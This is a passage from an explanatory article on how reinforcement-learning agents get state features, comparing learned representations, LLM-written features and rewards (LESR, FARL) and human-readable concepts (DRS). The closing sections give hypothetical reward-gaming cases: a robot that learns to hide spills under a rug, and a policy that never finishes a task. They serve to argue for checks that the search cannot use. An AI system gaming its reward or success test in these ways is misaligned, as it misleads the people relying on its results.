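Sutton's argument works best where computation can produce experience, as when a chess program plays against itself. A physical robot learns only as fast as it can move, and a system that doses insulin can't test dangerous doses on patients. *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks need many samples to learn how a general-purpose state relates to the reward, and that features that encode task knowledge reduce this number. Named features are also worth keeping because people can read them. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) points out that people can trace a bad decision to a misjudged concept and correct it.

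### What each training objective keeps

A network that learns φ needs a training objective, which determines what φ keeps. Suppose the vacuuming robot learns φ from camera images of the living room. The images show dirt, a television, the cord of the iron, and a window through which the robot can see whether it's raining. The reward depends on dirt and on whether the robot goes out onto the balcony in the rain. The table shows what one would expect from five kinds of objective:

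| What the network has to do | What φ tends to keep | What φ can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the image from φ's output | Anything that covers many pixels, including the television picture | The cord, which covers few |
| Predict φ's next output from the current output and the action | Whatever changes in a regular way | Random changes, such as a switch of channel |
| Recognise which images belong together | Whatever matching images have in common | Whatever the designer lets vary between matching images |
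| Make distances between outputs match differences in reward and next state | Dirt and rain | The television and the cord |
| Record what the agent's actions can change | Dirt and the cord | Rain |

*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) explains that the first objective is flawed because irrelevant details still matter for rebuilding the image. The second objective is often called self-prediction. φ could meet it by giving every input the same output, so engineers usually combine it with another objective, such as predicting the reward.

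The third objective is contrastive learning. Echchahed and Castro explain that its matching images can be close together in time or altered versions of the same picture. If the designer alters the colours, φ learns to ignore colour. This would be harmless in Pong but not in MsPacman, where the agent needs the ghosts' colours.

The fourth objective uses a bisimulation metric. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds one to a world model because the model's own representation typically mixes useful information with irrelevant visual detail. The agent then plans with the filtered representation. If the reward ignores the cord, this kind of filtering removes the cord from the planner's states.

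*Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) is an example of the last objective. It also notes that common methods of this type look ahead a fixed number of steps, chosen by the designer, and may miss later effects. If the iron falls four steps after the robot catches the cord, a method that looks three steps ahead may not connect the two.

A designer who chooses one of these objectives doesn't list features, but the choice can still determine whether the state includes the cord.

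### Do bisimulation objectives filter out noise?

*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* introduced deep bisimulation for control, or DBC. Earlier work had mostly tried to compute the distance between states. DBC instead trains φ so that the ordinary distance between two outputs equals the bisimulation distance, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, SAC, learns the policy from those outputs. In simplified form, the network minimises

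$$\Bigl(\|\varphi(x_1)-\varphi(x_2)\|-|r_1-r_2|-\gamma\,W(\hat P_1,\hat P_2)\Bigr)^2$$

for pairs of observations x₁ and x₂. Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards that followed, and W measures how different the predicted next outputs are.

For example, two images show the same dirty floor but different television pictures. Their outputs are 0.6 apart, the rewards are equal, and the predicted next outputs are 0.1 apart. With γ = 0.9, the target distance is 0.09, so training moves the two outputs closer together.

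The bisimulation metric from the earlier section compares two states under every action. DBC compares them only under the agent's current policy, which is easier to compute but can cause two problems. If the agent has never received a reward, a φ that merges all states makes the expression zero. The metric can also keep irrelevant inputs. When two actions are equally good, a policy may choose between them according to the television picture. The next states then differ, so the metric separates the two pictures even if the policy is optimal.

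In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025), Luo, Ni and colleagues tested such methods by comparing DBC and four later ones with two baselines. The baselines were SAC alone and DeepMDP, which trains φ to predict the reward and its own next output but uses no distances. The 370 test configurations combined simulated robot tasks with various kinds of noise. In 20 tasks the agents received numerical readings plus random numbers, and in 14 they received images with changed backgrounds. Each agent trained for about two million steps, with 12 random seeds per numerical configuration and five per image configuration.

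Of the later methods, SimSR did best on most numerical tasks and RAP on most image tasks. DBC was consistently the worst of the seven, while the two baselines did well. Earlier papers usually tested methods with a greyscale video in the background, which was barely more difficult than a plain background. Good scores on that test are therefore weak evidence that a method can filter out distractors.

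To find out why SimSR did well, Luo and colleagues added a standard normalisation step to the other methods' φ on six of the numerical tasks. Averaging their published scores over the six tasks gives these results, where the maximum is 1,000:

| Method | Trains φ on distances | Original | With added normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | No | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Yes | 226 | 312 |
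| DBC-normed | Yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Yes | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Yes | 776 | 772 |

Adding normalisation made little difference to SimSR, which already had its own. With normalisation, DeepMDP did about as well as SimSR without using distances. In another test, removing self-prediction from a basic version of SimSR greatly reduced its performance. Most of SimSR's advantage therefore came from normalisation and self-prediction rather than from the bisimulation distance.

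Reward is an indirect measure of filtering, so Luo and colleagues also measured it directly. For each observation, they created others with the same task-relevant state but different noise. If P is the average distance between their outputs and N is the average distance between the outputs of random observations, the denoising factor is

$$\frac{N-P}{N+P}.$$

The score is 1 if φ ignores the noise completely and 0 if noise changes the output as much as switching to a random observation does. With P = 0.2 and N = 0.8, it is 0.6. The researchers then trained separate copies of φ, each on a single objective, using data from the same type of agent. Copies trained only on distances removed some noise, but copies trained only on self-prediction removed more.

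To use this measure, someone must know which parts of an observation are noise. In these experiments, the noise was always something the agent couldn't influence, such as a video or random numbers. The cord is different because the robot can pull it, even though the reward doesn't depend on it. A high denoising factor therefore doesn't show whether φ has kept information about the cord.

### A language model that writes features

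Wang and colleagues let a language model write the features as ordinary code. Their method, LESR, repeats four steps:

1. The language model receives a description of the task, the meaning of each number in the state, and feedback from earlier rounds.
2. It writes several pairs of functions. One function in each pair computes new features from the state, and the other computes an extra reward that must use those features.
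3. For each pair, an agent trains for a short time. It receives the original state plus the new features, and its reward is the original reward plus a weighted amount of the extra reward.
4. The language model receives the results and suggests improvements.

A new agent then trains for longer with the best pair. The language model isn't used while an agent trains or acts, so it doesn't slow the agent down.

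In a maze where the state gave the coordinates of the agent and the target, the language model added the distance between them. After 500 training steps, the estimated values changed more smoothly across the maze. On two sets of benchmark tasks, LESR outperformed the best existing methods by an average of 29 per cent in reward and 30 per cent in success rate. These figures are for the complete method, so they don't separate the effect of the features from that of the extra reward.

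The feedback includes a Lipschitz constant for each feature, which measures how abruptly the reward changes with that feature:

$$\max_{t,t'}\frac{|r_t-r_{t'}|}{|x_t-x_{t'}|},$$

where x_t is the feature's value at step t and r_t is the reward. Wang and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that lower constants help a network learn values, and the language model uses them to identify features to drop. However, the constant depends on the units. Expressing a distance in centimetres instead of metres divides it by 100 without making the feature more useful.

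This measure also favours features that track the reward. If the reward doesn't depend on whether people are present, a flag for "person in the room" has a very high constant, because the reward changes while the flag stays the same. The language model may therefore drop the flag, though the agent still receives the original state, including the readings used to compute it.

The extra reward is riskier. Suppose reaching the target in a maze gives 1 and ends the episode, and the language model adds 0.05 for every step within a metre of the target. With γ = 0.99, waiting next to the target forever is worth 0.05 / 0.01 = 5, so the best policy never finishes. A designer would see the mistake when comparing the candidates by the original reward, but not by the total reward.

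### A robot hand with 111 inputs

*FARL* (Jin, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets language models design the whole training setup, including the features, the reward, the learning algorithm and its settings. The system runs experiments, looks for the reasons agents fail, and predicts what a change will do before testing it.

In one task, a simulated hand must pick up an object and hold it at a target position. The original state has 84 numbers. FARL added 20 distances and seven other features that describe how the palm, the object and the target relate to one another, for a total of 111 inputs. All 27 additions come from the original 84 numbers, so they add no information.

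After one round, the agents could reach and lift the object but didn't reliably carry it to the target. FARL compared 14 successful attempts with two less successful ones and proposed dropping the seven relational features. It predicted that the simpler input would help with carrying. To test this, it trained agents with 104 and 111 inputs, keeping the reward, algorithm, settings and random seeds the same. It then repeated the comparison with new settings. The table shows how often the trained agents completed the task:

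| Round | Inputs | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 104 | 1.3% | 92.3% | 12.3% | 35.3% |
| 12 | 111 | 0.7% | 97.3% | 74.7% | 57.6% |
| 13 | 104 | 87.3% | 94.0% | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| 13 | 111 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 93.7% | 97.1% |

The prediction was wrong. In round 12, agents without the seven features carried the object to the target in 38 per cent of attempts, compared with 60 per cent for agents that had them. FARL recorded the failed prediction but kept both sets of inputs for later tests.

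Most of the gap in completed tasks in round 12 comes from a single seed. In round 13, the larger set did better on all three seeds, but by an average of only about 6 percentage points. The new settings mattered much more, raising the smaller set's success rate by 56 points. In round 14, agents with the same 111 inputs and different settings never succeeded. An engineer who had compared features under only one group of settings could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

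The two other automated methods never completed the hand task, and an agent with the benchmark's standard inputs and reward succeeded 1 per cent of the time. Each of these agents trained for five million steps, but FARL used 408 million steps over its whole search, compared with 110 million and 55 million for the other two methods. FARL's 97.1 per cent success rate may be slightly too high, because the attempts used to measure it were also used in selecting the winning design.

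Extra features weren't always necessary. In a small grid where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and leave, FARL's best design used the original 148 inputs unchanged. With the same inputs and reward, one combination of algorithm and settings succeeded every time, while another succeeded 20 per cent of the time.

The results fit both sides of the dispute over hand-built features. A program found the features through a large search, as Sutton recommends. But the features are the kind of distances an engineer would write, and the search relied on people to describe the inputs and define success.

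### Concepts that a person can read

Raman and colleagues start with a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as "the paddle is in the upper half of the screen", and let a program choose a few for the agent to use. Their method, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), treats this choice as state abstraction, because two states with the same answers for the chosen concepts look identical to the agent.

DRS needs a policy that someone has already trained, which doesn't have to be readable. It uses that policy's Q-values to measure how different two states are:

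$$D(s,s')=\max_a|Q(s,a)-Q(s',a)|.$$

DRS then searches for a small set of concepts that separates the states with large differences. If the largest difference left between merged states is ε and the Q-values are optimal, the earlier loss bound for the approximate Q* rule applies. The proof that DRS finds the set with the smallest ε assumes that it separates pairs of states strictly in order of difference. Raman and colleagues relaxed this ordering in their experiments because it was too pessimistic, so the proof doesn't directly cover the version they tested.

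The experiments compared DRS with three simpler ways of choosing a quarter of the concepts. When the agent received the correct answer for every concept, DRS did best in four of five tasks, with rewards between 5 and 159 per cent higher than the best alternative, but it did poorly in Pong. DRS earned 44 per cent more in one of the four, a simulation of a diabetes patient in which the agent chooses an insulin dose every five minutes. In a separate test with bird photographs, DRS and a program that simply picked the concepts that varied most both chose the same 112 of 312 concepts that people had chosen by hand.

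A readable state also lets people correct the agent while it acts. Raman and colleagues simulated a user who corrected a random half of the selected concepts. With these corrections, agents using DRS's concepts earned 87 per cent more reward than agents using the alternatives in a grid task, but only 0.5 per cent more in the boxing game. Errors in recognising concepts can greatly reduce reward. In one balancing task, a network that recognised concepts with 85 per cent accuracy limited the reward to 43 out of 100.

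An engineer can read a list of hand-written features and work out which states φ merges. A learned φ may output 50 unnamed numbers, so the engineer has to test it instead. They can add a cord to a simulated image and see whether the output changes, or train a second network to detect the cord from φ's output. Both tests require someone to think of the cord first. Readable concepts make it easier to notice problems nobody was looking for, such as the Pong agents' reliance on the opponent's paddle. But even if "cord on the floor" is on the list of concepts, DRS won't select it if the reference policy's Q-values are the same with and without a cord.

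### When one program writes both the features and the reward

None of these methods removes the designer's choices, as Brooks argued, and some of those choices now affect many features at once:

| Method | What people still choose |
|---|---|
| Learned φ | The sensors, the training objective and, for testing, what counts as noise |
| LESR | The original state and reward, the prompt, and the measures used as feedback |
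| FARL | The available inputs and their descriptions, and the test of success |
| DRS | The list of concepts, how many to keep, and the reward used to train the reference policy |

An engineer who writes a reward for someone else's features may notice an error in them. If one program writes both the features and the reward, the same error can appear in both. For example, the program might mix up two columns and compute the distance from the hand to the table instead of to the object. The policy is then rewarded for moving the hand toward the table and receives an accurate measurement of that distance, so training goes smoothly and the reward rises despite the error.

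LESR requires the extra reward to use the new features, so an error in a feature can easily carry over into the reward. In FARL, the reward code receives the original observations no matter what φ gives the policy, so dropping a feature from φ doesn't hide it from the reward. Jin and colleagues also set the test of success before the search begins, and the search can't change it. In the example with the mixed-up columns, this test would show that the hand never moves the object.

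The test can have gaps of its own. Suppose FARL designed the vacuuming robot and the test used only the ceiling camera. A reward that led the robot to pull the rug over spills would get the same score as one that led it to clean. The robot might learn to cover spills sooner than to clean them, and because FARL compares designs after short training runs, it might well keep the reward that led to covering them. Adding the weight of the dust bag to the test would help, but the search would then favour any design that exploits the new test. The designer therefore also needs a check that the search doesn't use, such as looking under the rug.
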